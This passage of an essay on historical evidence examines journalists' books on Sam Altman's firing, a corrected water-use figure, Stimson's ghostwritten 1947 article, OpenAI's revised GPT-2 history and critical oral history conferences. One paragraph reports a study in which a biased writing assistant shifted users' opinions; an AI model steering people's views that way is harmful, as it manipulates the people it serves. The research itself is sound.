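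Sutskever also wrote a second memo, critical of Brockman, and sent it to the board. At the deposition, Agnolucci confirmed that lawyers had copies and said that Musk's side had known about the memo for some time but never asked for it. Molo disagreed and said he would take the matter to the judge. An archivist Sutskever trusted could ask him to deposit a copy under embargo, and could ask how he knew what he wrote in it, as Eddy did about the first memo.

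## Journalists' books and podcasts built on interviews

Reporters interviewed many of the people at OpenAI well before Musk's lawyers questioned them. The Wall Street Journal had a podcast series about the company by early 2024, and two long books followed in May 2025. Most people who know about Altman's firing probably learned of it from accounts like these. Historians will need them too, because reporters spoke to many people who have never testified. However, readers can seldom find out who supplied a particular detail.

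### How reporters rebuild a scene

Reporters interview as many participants as will talk, and promise some of them anonymity. They compare the accounts, look for messages or calendar entries that confirm the dates, and write up the event as a continuous scene, often with dialogue. Before publication they usually put the main claims to the people the story shows in a bad light. Some also hire a fact-checker, an expense American book publishers generally leave to the author.

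Fact-checkers can catch a wrong date or job title, but a scene with a single witness is harder to check because they can only ask the same person again. That person may repeat a mistake with great confidence, as students in the Challenger study did.

In *Fear* (2018), a book about the Trump White House, Bob Woodward told readers that a quotation or thought he attributes to someone may come from that person, from a colleague with direct knowledge, or from notes and other documents. A reporter who follows this convention may describe what an executive was thinking without having spoken to the executive.

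Keach Hagey's article on Altman's firing, an excerpt from her biography of him that The Wall Street Journal published on 28 March 2025, shows how hard it is to trace a line of dialogue to its source. *The Real Story Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, by the blogger lennxa, reproduces a passage in which Hagey wrote that the article drew on interviews with dozens of people who had lived through the events. By Hagey's account, Sutskever emailed Toner in late September 2023 to ask whether she could talk the next day. On the phone he hesitated, then told her, "You should talk to Mira more."

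Sutskever later testified that he had not spoken to Hagey for the article. The line therefore probably came from Toner, from someone she or Sutskever had told, or from a note of the call. Toner had good reason to remember a hint that led to the firing of a chief executive, so the gist is probably right. Her memory of the exact wording would be much weaker after eighteen months unless she had written it down that day, and readers can't tell from the quotation marks whether she did.

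An accurate scene can still mislead. Hagey's article opens with a dinner at which the investor Peter Thiel warned Altman that "the safety people" would destroy OpenAI. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi thought the conversation had probably taken place, but complained that opening with it suggests the board fired Altman over AI safety. Hagey's reporting later in the article points instead to Altman's conduct towards directors and staff. An author can only open with a scene that someone present was willing to describe, so the most vivid parts of a book partly reflect who agreed to talk.

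Reported podcasts use the same methods. The Journal's *Artificial* (2024) begins its episode on the firing with Altman in a Las Vegas hotel room, opening his laptop for a meeting. Listeners can hear doubt or anger in the voices of people who agreed to go on tape, which may not come through in print, but the narrator still has to fill in the scenes that nobody recorded. Hagey works for the same newspaper, so a historian should not assume that her article and the podcast are independent.

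Descriptions can also take a side in a dispute. The episode notes for Huet (2024), *OpenAI Part 5*, call Altman's firing a "coup", a word that thezvi considers misleading and attributes to Altman's allies. WilmerHale later confirmed that the directors had the legal power to remove their chief executive.

### Three books and the access behind them

Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, came out on the same day as *Empire of AI* by Karen Hao, another technology reporter, who had previously worked for Hagey's newspaper. *Empire of AI* tells the story of OpenAI as part of a larger argument that AI companies behave like colonial empires. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is about Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind.

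| | Hagey, *The Optimist* | Hao, *Empire of AI* | Mallaby, *The Infinity Machine* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | More than 250 | More than 300, with around 260 people | Hundreds of hours in all |
| Time with the central figure | Hours with Altman | None | More than 30 hours with Hassabis |
| The company's attitude | Took part | Promised to cooperate, by Hao's account, but did not | Gave access for three years |

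These totals are less exact than they look. The American publisher of *The Optimist* reports more than 250 interviews and the British publisher more than 200. The figure of thirty hours for Hassabis comes from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), where Mallaby is a fellow, while the publisher's figure of hundreds of hours also covers colleagues, detractors and rivals. A historian can't tell from any of these numbers how many people saw a particular event.

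Hao gives the clearest breakdown of her interviewees. Of the 260, about 90 had worked at OpenAI and another 40 at Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind or the data company Scale AI, according to *Decolonizing the Future*, an interview with her (Hendrix, 2025). Roughly half came from outside those companies. She also used correspondence and other documents. One interviewee, Mophat Okinyi, worked for a contractor in Kenya, sorting violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could build a filter. Okinyi, who spoke under his own name, is the kind of narrator that Higgins found missing from Fermilab's archive.

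Altman did not speak to Hao. Before the books came out, he wrote that OpenAI had taken part in only two, by Hagey and the journalist Ashlee Vance, and that some other people were intent on "twisting things". Hao told Mashable that OpenAI had promised for months to cooperate with her. The refusal did not necessarily make her account of events less accurate, since she had many other sources inside the company, but it left her without Altman's explanations of his own conduct.

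The reviews show the effects of access. Transformer's *Book Review* preferred Hagey's book overall but found her sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word, especially about the agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising OpenAI. It found Hao better on that episode but too ready to accept the arguments of the industry's critics.

Access also gives journalists material that only the subject can supply, and historians have to treat it as recollection. Altman told Hagey that as a child in St Louis he already thought computers would one day learn to think. Transformer's reviewer took this as a sign of how little he has changed. That may be right, but Altman could also be remembering a past that suits the man he became, as Thomson's veterans did. Early in college, Altman supposedly wrote a list of what he wanted to work on, with AI at the top. If the list survives, it is much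 better evidence than the childhood memory.

Mallaby's interviews could be the most valuable of the three sets because of when he started. According to *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, he has said that he negotiated his access to Hassabis in November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Any recordings from the following months would show what the head of the leading rival lab thought while the industry was changing around him. The finished book can't show this as well, because Mallaby chose and arranged the quotations after he knew what had happened. Digitopoly's *Book review* (2026) calls the book charming and praises its intimacy. Historians would also want to know whether Google could read or approve any quotations in return for the access.

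Transformer's reviewer wrote that Hao corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's book. Hao and Hagey could not have copied each other's finished books, but they were reporting on the same small group of people. Thezvi inferred that Mira Murati was a key source for the complaints against Altman and presumably for Hagey's article, but stressed that he had no inside information. If he is right, a historian who cites Sutskever's memo, Hagey and Hao on one of those complaints may be relying on Murati for all three.

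The two books are stronger where another witness had direct knowledge. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises Hagey's reporting that Altman told the board a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later found it had approved only one. Toner could confirm this herself, and the committee's minutes, if it kept any, would show how many it approved. It therefore makes more sense to assess these books claim by claim than to judge the reliability of either as a whole.

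Reporters can rely less on memory by obtaining documents. In 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word article about Altman in The New Yorker. Lawfare described the article as a cohesive narrative "with receipts". Sources still choose which documents to hand over, as Murati did with her screenshots, but a company can dispute the documents' authenticity or supply missing pages.

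### Two sentences put to Sutskever

Outsiders can rarely test this kind of reporting against the person it describes. One exception came in October 2025, six months after Hagey's article appeared, when Eddy read two sentences from it to Sutskever during his deposition. Earlier that day, Sutskever had told Musk's lawyer that he was not familiar with the article. He also said he did not know who had spoken to Hagey.

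He confirmed that he had been waiting for a favourable board but denied that he had expected the staff to cheer. He rejected Eddy's word "planning" for the wait, because for a long time removal had not seemed feasible. He did not say whether the staff's reaction had astounded him, as Hagey had also written.

Both sentences describe Sutskever's state of mind, but other people could have had more evidence for one than for the other. Sutskever had discussed Altman's conduct with the independent directors and written them his memo, so several people could have told Hagey that he wanted a change and had been waiting for his chance. Only Sutskever and anyone he confided in may have known how he expected the staff to feel. Hagey's source could have heard him say it or guessed it from his surprise.

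Reports of acts that can be checked have held up better. Hagey wrote that Sutskever had collected examples of Altman's behaviour, largely from screenshots that Murati supplied, and Sutskever confirmed this under oath. The New York Times reported in the week of the firing that Toner had told executives that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever, who was at the meeting, testified that she had said something to that effect, and he thought she had put it even more directly. A room full of people heard the remark, and at least some were angry enough to repeat it soon afterwards.

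Sutskever's denial doesn't settle what he expected, either. He was speaking almost two years later, knowing that nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to quit. Fischhoff and Beyth's work suggests that this knowledge would make him less likely to remember expecting them to cheer. His account is still better evidence than an anonymous colleague's, because only he had direct access to his expectations. A message he sent on the day of the firing would be better evidence than either.

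The most important allegation remains unresolved. According to thezvi's summary, Hagey reported that Altman had told Sutskever that another director, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner off the board, and that McCauley had said no such thing. Thezvi thought this lie alone justified the firing. Sutskever testified that he had discussed Toner's removal with Altman but didn't remember the specifics. A historian should ask each of them separately, because McCauley can say what she told Altman, but only Altman and Sutskever can say what Altman told Sutskever.

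Two sentences are a tiny sample of a long article, and a lawyer chose them because they might help her client. Still, they support a working rule that a historian can provisionally accept a careful reporter's description of an act that several people witnessed. A description of a person's unspoken thought is evidence only of what someone close to that person believed, unless the person is the named source.

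### A thousandfold error in Chile

A reader's challenge to one of Hao's figures went very differently, because he could do the arithmetic himself. She had written about residents of Cerrillos, near Santiago, who opposed a data centre that Google wanted to build there. Google had told the Chilean government that the centre could use 169 litres of drinking water a second. Hao wrote that this could be more than a thousand times what the entire population of about 88,000 used.

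Those numbers can't all be right. At 169 litres a second, the centre would use about 14.6 million litres a day, or 166 litres for each resident. If that were a thousand times what residents used, each would use about a sixth of a litre a day, less than a glass of water, for drinking, cooking and washing combined.

Andy Masley, who ran an effective altruism group in Washington and had been questioning popular claims about AI's water use, raised the problem in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading* (2025). Hao replied in November 2025 with material that made him more confident that the figure was a thousand times too large. She and her Chilean collaborator then found that a government document had labelled the community's residential water use in litres instead of cubic metres, which are 1,000 litres each.

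Hao acknowledged the error and thanked Masley on Twitter, as WIRED (2025) reported. In December she published a correction that included the faulty document and her calculation (Hao, 2025). The centre could use about 5.33 billion litres a year, and residents had used about 5.10 billion litres in 2019, so the ratio was 1.045, not more than a thousand. She sent her publisher a new sentence saying that the centre could use more water than the whole population. She accepted that a sense-check of the document would have prevented the mistake, and took full responsibility.

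An ordinary fact-check might well have missed this error, because Hao's sentence matched the document. Masley could check whether the document itself was plausible because the book gave the flow rate and the population. Hao could trace the cause because she could reopen the document. If an anonymous official had told her the figure over the phone, she could only have asked the official again.

The argument continued after the correction. Masley estimated that the centre would use about 0.22 times as much water as the community, roughly a fifth of Hao's corrected figure. Hao's figure is the most that Google could draw under its permit, and some critics wanted her to reduce it to reflect likely use. She refused, partly because researchers have not agreed on how large the reduction should be and partly because companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, had asked to raise the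 limit at three data centres in Spain by 48%. This makes the wording "could use" defensible, but a reader might easily read it as a forecast.

In the same post, Hao also corrected a passage about AI's worldwide water footprint, which she had taken from researchers at the University of California, Riverside. She had written that AI could "consume" the water, but the right term was "use" or "withdrawal", because much of the water a plant withdraws returns to its source. The first printing contains these errors, and her May 2025 interview with Hendrix still contains the thousandfold comparison, so a historian who cites her book or interviews needs to check the edition and date.

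Corrections can also become inaccurate when they are retold. Hao's figure for the data centre's water use came directly from Google, and the error was in the figure for the residents' use. But according to its description, a July 2026 podcast by Bateman and Masley (2026) explains why a bestselling book overestimated "AI's water use" by a factor of a thousand.

### Extracts and full recordings

Some journalists publish interviews in the speakers' own words and call the result an oral history. In April 2025 Quanta Magazine published John Pavlus's *When ChatGPT Broke an Entire Field: An Oral History*. He interviewed 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing, which tries to get computers to handle human language, about how large language models had overturned their work.

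Pavlus cut the interviews into short passages and arranged them roughly in order of events, with each speaker's name attached. This preserves who said what and puts disagreements side by side, such as those over whether a model that predicts text can understand it. As in McLean's series, though, the reader doesn't see the questions. Adjacent quotations can also look like an exchange, although each speaker was talking only to Pavlus.

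Dwarkesh Patel's *The Scaling Era*, which he wrote with Gavin Leech, uses much the same technique. It groups extracts from his podcast under themes such as scaling and safety, so extracts from 2023 and 2025 can appear side by side. The date of each extract is more important than its theme, because a researcher's forecast means something different before and after the release it concerns. Patel started the podcast in 2020, so whatever his guests told him about 2019, the first year in the book's subtitle, is recollection.

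Unlike Quanta, Patel has published the long conversations behind his extracts, with transcripts. Readers can look up the question, hear how quickly the guest answered and notice which follow-ups the guest avoided. The full episodes also occasionally include company history. In May 2024 John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on ChatGPT, told Patel that it grew partly out of a project on answering questions using a web browser. He said the team made the next version conversational because people asking questions want to ask follow-ups. Schulman helped to make that decision, but he gave this explanation eighteen months after ChatGPT had become famous.

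Neither work fully meets the Oral History Association's definition. Patel's book and podcast come closer than Quanta's article because he prepares thoroughly, records long interviews, and publishes extracts that anyone can check. But he controls the files, and the published version may leave out passages that he or a guest wanted to cut. He could fix most of these problems by depositing the unedited audio with a library and agreeing terms with his guests. Quanta would also need to release its interviews, or at least let researchers read the transcripts.

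### Depositing a reporter's notes

Journalists have occasionally given an archive the material behind a book. In the 1970s the writer Pamela McCorduck interviewed many of the founders of AI research, including John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, for *Machines Who Think* (1979). Carnegie Mellon University, where Newell and Simon worked, now holds the interviews, and historians use them to study questions she was not asking. Depositing them was relatively easy because most of her interviewees were academics speaking under their own names about work they were proud of.

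Woodward and Carl Bernstein had a harder problem, because their reporting on Watergate depended on secret sources. In 2003 the University of Texas at Austin bought their notes and drafts for $5 million, and they agreed to withhold anything that identified a confidential source until that person died. The collection opened in early 2005. A few months later Mark Felt, formerly the second most senior official at the FBI, revealed that he was the source they had called Deep Throat.

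Researchers have since used the notes to challenge the reporters. In the 2008 book *In Nixon's Web*, Ed Gray, whose father was the FBI's acting director during Watergate, argued that Deep Throat was a composite of several people. Part of his evidence was a page in the file on Felt that recorded an interview with Donald Santarelli, a Justice Department official. The archivist responsible for the papers thought someone had probably misfiled the page, since a carbon copy was with the notes on Santarelli. Anyone could ask to see that page, but researchers cannot yet check accounts of Sutskever's phone call to Toner in this way.

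Reporters have good reasons to be wary of archiving their interview notes. A source who agreed to help with an article did not agree to appear in an archive, and in a field as small as AI safety, a reader could identify someone from the date of a call or the meeting they described. An employee whose name leaked could lose their job or face a claim for breaking a confidentiality agreement. An archive may also be less able than a newspaper to resist a court order. If sources expected reporters' notes to end up in a library, some would stop talking, which would leave historians with less than they have now.

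These objections apply mainly to confidential sources. They matter much less for Altman's hours of interviews with Hagey and Hassabis's with Mallaby, apart from anything said off the record, and for Hao's interviews with people who chose to be named. For anonymous interviews, a reporter can ask at the time whether the source would let the interview be deposited and kept closed for a fixed period or until the source dies. Hagey's sources on the firing would be easier to ask now than in twenty years, when some may be impossible to trace.

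A reporter who can't deposit any interview material could leave a short memo for each disputed scene, stating how many sources were present and whether any had made notes. Historians could then estimate how many independent witnesses there were without learning their names. The memo would not identify sources from a large meeting, but it would identify those from a phone call between two people, so the reporter might have to seal it in that case.

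Interviewers also need to settle who owns the interviews. In 2022 Woodward released recordings of his interviews with Donald Trump as an audiobook. Trump sued him and his publisher, claiming a share of the copyright, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2025. A signed agreement at the time of the interviews, the kind oral historians routinely request, could have settled the question before the lawsuit.

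## Ghostwritten memoirs and companies' own histories

Readers of Hagey's and Hao's books can't always tell who supplied a detail, but they know who wrote the text. A ghostwritten account is published under one person's name although someone else wrote most or all of it, so its readers don't know who wrote the text either. Historians have documented one such account unusually well. It concerns the American decision to drop atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

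### Who wrote Henry Stimson's article

McGeorge Bundy, a young Harvard academic who was helping Henry Stimson with his memoirs, wrote most of the article that Harper's Magazine published under Stimson's name in February 1947. Stimson had been secretary of war when the United States dropped the atomic bombs. *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947) promised an exact description of what he and his colleagues had thought and done, based on the records and "my clear recollection". Time's *Least Abhorrent Choice* attributed the article to "Stimson's pen".

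The idea came from James Conant, the president of Harvard, who had sat on the committee that recommended using the bomb. In August 1946 The New Yorker had given a whole issue to John Hersey's *Hiroshima*, which follows six survivors. Greg Mitchell's *A Magazine Story Opened Eyes to Hiroshima's Horror* (Mother Jones, 2020) quotes the letter Conant then wrote to Harvey Bundy, Stimson's former assistant and McGeorge's father. Conant feared that a small minority of critics would distort history for later generations. He wanted someone of Stimson's standing to publish a "statement of fact", and he listed the points it should make.

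Accounts differ on the government's role in the article. History News Network reports that the Truman administration commissioned it at Conant's suggestion, while Mother Jones reports that the White House was not directly involved. President Truman separately urged Stimson to "straighten out the record". The Mother Jones account fits the letters better, since Conant took his idea to Stimson's circle and Truman's letter reads as encouragement.

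McGeorge Bundy collected rough drafts from his father, from General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, and from two others. Danner (1999), in *Members of the Club*, a review of Kai Bird's biography of McGeorge Bundy and his brother, says that Bundy relied heavily on his father's memo, which was full of inaccuracies. Stimson and Bundy then sent the manuscript to Conant, who had them cut the discussion of whether Japan might have surrendered earlier if the United States had promised that it could keep its emperor. Conant also wrote a passage arguing against demonstrating the bomb before using it on people. Stimson told a friend that he had rarely had "so much doubt at the last minute" about a paper.

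### Alternatives and casualties

According to the article, the advisory committee considered giving Japan a detailed warning or exploding a bomb over an uninhabited area, and rejected both as impractical. The bomb might fail to go off, and the United States had none to waste. A panel of four leading physicists could see no acceptable alternative to direct military use. That left an invasion, starting in November 1945, which Stimson "was informed" might cause over a million casualties among American forces alone.

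Casualties include the wounded and missing as well as the dead, but many people have since treated the figure as a death count. Even Mother Jones, which is highly critical of the article, describes the figure as an estimate of a million American lives saved.

The article also doesn't say who informed Stimson. Danner summarizes Bird as saying that Stimson and Bundy agreed, without evidence, to use a "nice round figure". The historian Barton Bernstein reported in 1986 that military planners expected far fewer casualties. Inkstick's *What Oppenheimer Misses About the Decision to Drop the Bomb* cites his figures of about 40,000 American dead and 150,000 wounded for the invasion plan the planners thought most likely. The total is about a fifth of the article's figure.

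Higher estimates did circulate in 1945. That May, former president Herbert Hoover sent Truman a memo warning of 500,000 to a million American deaths. Bernstein maintained there was no proof Truman had seen it, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Hiroshima Revisited* reports that D. M. Giangreco, an editor at Military Review, found documents in Truman's presidential library that support the president's version. These documents weaken the charge that officials invented the large numbers after the war. But Army staff who reviewed Hoover's memo thought his figure much too high, and nobody has shown that Stimson's million came from it.

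### What the editors left out

Conant's cut was incomplete, because the article still reprints a memo that Stimson wrote to Truman on 2 July 1945. In it, Stimson advised telling Japan that it might keep a constitutional monarchy under the same dynasty, which he thought would substantially improve the chances of surrender. Bundy could easily drop this theme from his own prose, but he couldn't alter the memo without falsifying it. The article then notes that the Allies' ultimatum to Japan followed the memo closely but did not mention the emperor. An attentive reader in 1947 could have asked who had taken the offer out, and why.

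Another omission was harder to notice because researchers could not read Stimson's diary until 1959. He wrote in it repeatedly about the advantage the bomb would give the United States in dealing with the Soviet Union. Sherwin (1995), in *Hiroshima as Politics and History*, points out that the article leaves this motive out and gives only one, saving American lives by ending the war quickly.

In 1948 Stimson and Bundy published a memoir, *On Active Service in Peace and War*, this time with both names on the cover. In it Stimson accepted that an earlier promise about the emperor might have shortened the war. So he had not forgotten the question when the article appeared, and the most likely reason the article left it out is Conant's request.

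### What made the checking possible

Bernstein (1993), in *Seizing the contested terrain of early nuclear history*, and James Hershberg, in a biography of Conant from the same year, reconstructed how the article was written. They could do this because the contributors worked in different places and argued by post, so letters record many of the changes. The letters ended up in several collections, including Stimson's papers at Yale and Truman's presidential library, so no single contributor could have removed them all.

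These letters show purposes that the article leaves out. In January 1947 Stimson told Truman that he had written it partly to satisfy educators and historians, "that rather difficult class of the community" that would educate the next generation. Conant later told Stimson that the Russians would accept American proposals on atomic weapons only if they believed the United States was ready to use the bomb again, and that criticism of Hiroshima undermined this belief. Readers of Harper's did not know that the article was also meant to strengthen America's position against Moscow.

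The checking took decades, and in the meantime Harper's let any newspaper reprint the article for free. The Washington Post printed all of it. Sherwin judges that perhaps most historians accepted Stimson's explanation for a long time. When American Heritage reprinted the article in 2026 as *Why We Used the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947), its editors wrote only that the essay was "attributed to" him.

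A company's staff would probably now write an article about the company's history in one shared document on its servers. A lawyer would probably be among the editors, which gives the company a reason to claim that the drafts are privileged. An outside ghostwriter is the person most likely to have separate notes, so an archivist who wants to know how an executive's memoir was written could start with the ghostwriter, though the ghostwriter's contract may require confidentiality.

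### Ghostwriters, co-writers and edited tapes

People can share the work of writing in several ways, which cause different problems for historians.

| Form | Wording | Chronology | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed ghostwriter | The writer's, approved by the named person | The writer arranges events, often from documents the named person has not looked at for years | The named person takes all of it in public |
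| Named co-writer | Mixed, and readers can't tell whose sentence is whose | The co-writer may fill gaps with research | Shared on the cover, though the main author usually answers for the facts |
| Edited tapes | The speaker's, without the questions and repetitions | The editor may join passages spoken on different days | The speaker for the statements, the editor for selection and order |
| Unsigned company text | Several employees' | The company chooses where the story starts | The company, with no individual for a historian to question |

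Memoirs edited from tapes are the easiest to check if someone preserves the recordings. Nikita Khrushchev recorded his memoirs after his colleagues removed him as Soviet leader in 1964, and Strobe Talbott translated and edited them as *Khrushchev Remembers* (1970). Columbia University's oral history collection received tapes, so scholars can compare them with the book. A 1990 volume added passages that the people around Khrushchev had thought too dangerous to release, including his claim that Fidel Castro had proposed a nuclear strike on the United States.

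Technology leaders tend to name their co-writers. Satya Nadella published *Hit Refresh* (2017) "with" his Microsoft colleagues Greg Shaw and Jill Tracie Nichols. Shaw also has a credit on *Reprogramming the American Dream* (2020) by Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. If the two executives describe the company's turn to AI in similar words, they may agree, or Shaw may have chosen the words both times. A historian can see that possibility from the credits, but can't tell from them who drafted which chapter.

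Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, wrote *The Coming Wave* (2023) with Michael Bhaskar, a publisher and former writer in residence at DeepMind. Bhaskar had already published a book about whether big new ideas are becoming rarer, so he may have contributed much to the passages on the history of invention. But the account of DeepMind's attempts to gain more independence after Google bought it in 2014 must rest mainly on Suleyman's knowledge, because he took part in the negotiations. If Bhaskar kept notes or recordings of their conversations, they would be worth archiving.

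### The case for using such accounts

One defense of these sources is that the named person approves the text. *Hit Refresh* appeared while Nadella was running Microsoft, so it represents his public position as well as if he had written it alone. It is weaker evidence of what he remembered, because an executive can approve a colleague's version of a meeting without recalling the meeting. Stimson approved his article despite serious doubts, and readers could not tell which parts he doubted.

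Such texts also show how people want others to see them. Stimson feared that his friends would think him "cold blooded and cruel", but he ended the article by saying that he could have put things more gently and had thought it unwise. Whether he or Bundy wrote that sentence, Stimson chose to present himself publicly as accepting the deaths he had helped to cause.

Finally, the article disclosed dates, meetings and memos that were new to the public, and revealed that the two bombs were the only ones ready. Suleyman's book likewise gives a participant's view of talks that Google has said little about. A historian can accept such details provisionally, particularly if the author gained nothing by including them, and look for a document from the time to check them against.

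### OpenAI's account of GPT-2

OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment* in March 2025 without any individual's signature. It explains why the company favours iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, learning from how people use it and then improving the safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Its example was GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs.

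Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected within days. He had helped devise the release strategy for GPT-2, according to Weights & Biases' *An Interview With Miles Brundage From OpenAI*. In posts on X quoted in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Brundage wrote that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, and that none of the caution was based on expecting a sudden jump to AGI. He thought the company was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

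Readers can check much of the dispute against what OpenAI published in 2019. In February it announced that it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications", a passage AbuAssar reproduces in *OpenAI's GPT-2*. It instead released a much smaller version as an experiment in responsible disclosure. MIT Technology Review reported that in May the company switched to a "staged release" of steadily larger versions.

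In August OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 half the size of the full model. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that more than five groups had told the company they had replicated GPT-2, and that researchers at Cornell had found synthetic text could convince people. OpenAI published the full model in November. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, it called the process a "test case" that it hoped would help developers of future powerful models.

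Brundage is right that misuse was the reason OpenAI gave in public, and that the company released the model in steps and shared lessons along the way. But "100% consistent" goes too far, because OpenAI adopted the staged plan only in May, after first saying it would withhold the trained model. The 2025 post also has some support, since OpenAI described GPT-2 in 2019 as practice for more powerful systems, but that doesn't show the company expected a sudden jump.

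The public record can't show what staff privately believed. Brundage can describe his own views and the discussions he attended, but he has a stake in the reputation of a policy he helped design. Several of his colleagues from 2019, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later left to found Anthropic, and an interviewer could ask each of them separately what they had expected.

OpenAI was also writing with hindsight when it called its caution over GPT-2 outsized in 2025, since the model was by then known to have caused no disaster. Thezvi argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the concerns look silly only in retrospect, and that the point of a gradual release is to find out whether a model is dangerous while the developer can still stop.

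The text of the post has also changed. Thezvi copied a version in which OpenAI called its caution "disproportionate" and wrote that it "didn't release" GPT-2. The current page has "outsized" and "initially didn't release". Nolan quoted "outsized" on 7 March, two days after Brundage's criticism, so OpenAI seems to have revised the post almost at once. Adding "initially" corrected a factual error, since the company did release the full model in 2019. But the page doesn't note the revision, so a historian who cites it today could judge Brundage's criticism against a milder text than the one he may have read. Anyone studying a company's statements needs dated copies, preferably saved on the day of publication.

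### Statements drafted by language models

Historians using more recent statements also have to ask whether a person wrote the first draft. In 2025 Weixin Liang, James Zou and colleagues estimated that by late 2024, language models had produced or substantially changed up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases and nearly 14% of the text in United Nations press releases. Their collection included more than 500,000 corporate press releases. They calculated which mixture of text from before ChatGPT and model-generated text best matched the word frequencies in newer documents.

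This method estimates the share of machine-written text in a whole collection, but can't identify which releases a model drafted. It may also miss text that people have edited heavily. A historian can conclude that any press release from this period may be partly machine-written, but needs other evidence to tell whether a particular one is.

Some authors and companies disclose that AI helped with their writing. Suleyman opens his book with a passage and then tells readers that an AI wrote it. OpenAI stated in its 2023 safety report on GPT-4 that it had used the model for summarising, formatting and copyediting. In June 2025 Anthropic ran a blog that Claude drafted and employees edited, but soon took it down. Few executives disclose AI help in their letters or social media posts.

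An AI draft may affect the opinions of the person who signs it. In a 2023 study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Those who had the assistant leaned towards its side both in their posts and in a survey afterwards. An executive who edits a model's explanation of a cancelled release could likewise come to believe it and later repeat it sincerely in an interview.

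Models could also be a new kind of common source. If two labs explain similar decisions in nearly the same words, their staff may have talked to each other or asked the same model for a draft. Historians could at least question Bundy. *Historical Inquiry and the Public Memory* reports that he later conceded that the 1947 article had left out policymakers' hope that the bomb would strengthen America's position in postwar diplomacy. But a company may have withdrawn the model that drafted a statement before any historian takes an interest in the statement.

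A saved chat, however, could record the drafting better than Bundy's letters. It would contain the executive's instructions word for word, with the date and every rejected version. An instruction to explain a delay without mentioning a failed test, for example, would reveal more than the published statement. Interviewers could ask narrators whether such chats still exist, and whether they would deposit them with the recording under the same embargo.

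## Group interviews with documents for government decisions

Historians checked Stimson's article mostly after the people behind it had died, but McGeorge Bundy, who drafted it, lived long enough for scholars to check his memory of another decision in person. He was President Kennedy's national security adviser during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. In 1987 he and other former officials reviewed the crisis with historians, using declassified papers.

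James Blight, a psychologist by training, helped organise that meeting. He and his wife, Janet Lang, developed the method, which they call critical oral history. The University of Maryland's *Critical Oral History Conference Series* describes the method as combining declassified documents, firsthand testimony from former officials, and critical questioning by historians and policy scholars.

### How a conference works

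The organisers choose a decision that went wrong or nearly did, and that has surviving decision-makers on more than one side. Blight likes to call such an event "a royal international screw-up", according to UNH Magazine's *Wage Peace, Not War*. They then gather documents, which can require a lawsuit. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that works to open government files, sued to obtain the letters between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The organisers put the most useful papers in a briefing book, which ran to several volumes for a 2002 conference in Havana.

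Former opponents and scholars then meet for several days, with the documents in front of them. Nobody reads out a prepared paper. The organisers record the discussion and publish an edited transcript, often with the documents.

UNH Magazine describes the documents and scholars as both checks on memory and prompts for it. These purposes can conflict, as they did with the outlines Kuhn sent to physicists, and witnesses who talk together also influence one another. Organisers could record a separate interview with each participant before sending out any documents.

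The method also depends on who is willing to come. Lang told UNH Magazine that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, let the organisers use him as "bait". Without him, Fidel Castro would probably have stayed away. Blight and Lang cited Henry Kissinger, who attended one conference, as an example of someone less willing. Officials ready to discuss their mistakes in public are therefore likely to be overrepresented. McNamara had long considered the missile crisis the best-managed foreign policy crisis, but after the 2002 conference he summed up its lessons as "We're damn lucky to be here", according to the Arms Control Association's *Forty Years After 13 Days*.

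### What the Cuban conferences uncovered

The conferences on the Cuban missile crisis brought in participants from one country at a time. Nearly all the surviving members of Kennedy's crisis committee met in Florida in 1987, and three Soviet experts joined many of them in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that October. A Cuban delegation took part in the Moscow meeting in January 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Participants Meet in Moscow*. Castro attended the Havana meeting in January 1992. According to dwkcommentaries' *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*, that meeting included 16 people who had taken part in the crisis, 14 scholars and 14 others.

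Having Soviet participants present produced corrections that an American interviewer might never have obtained. In Moscow, Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted that he had edited *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir of the Cuban Missile Crisis, to hide part of the settlement. Robert Kennedy had written explicitly in his diary that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey as part of the deal. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in 1962, was also there and knew about the bargain, so there was little point in keeping the secret.

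The most important claim came in Havana from General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment. He revealed that the Soviet forces also had tactical nuclear weapons, short-range arms meant for use against an invading army, and said their commanders had permission to fire them if American troops landed. American planners in 1962 had seen a launcher that could carry such warheads but discounted the possibility that any were on the island, so no American official could have told historians about them.

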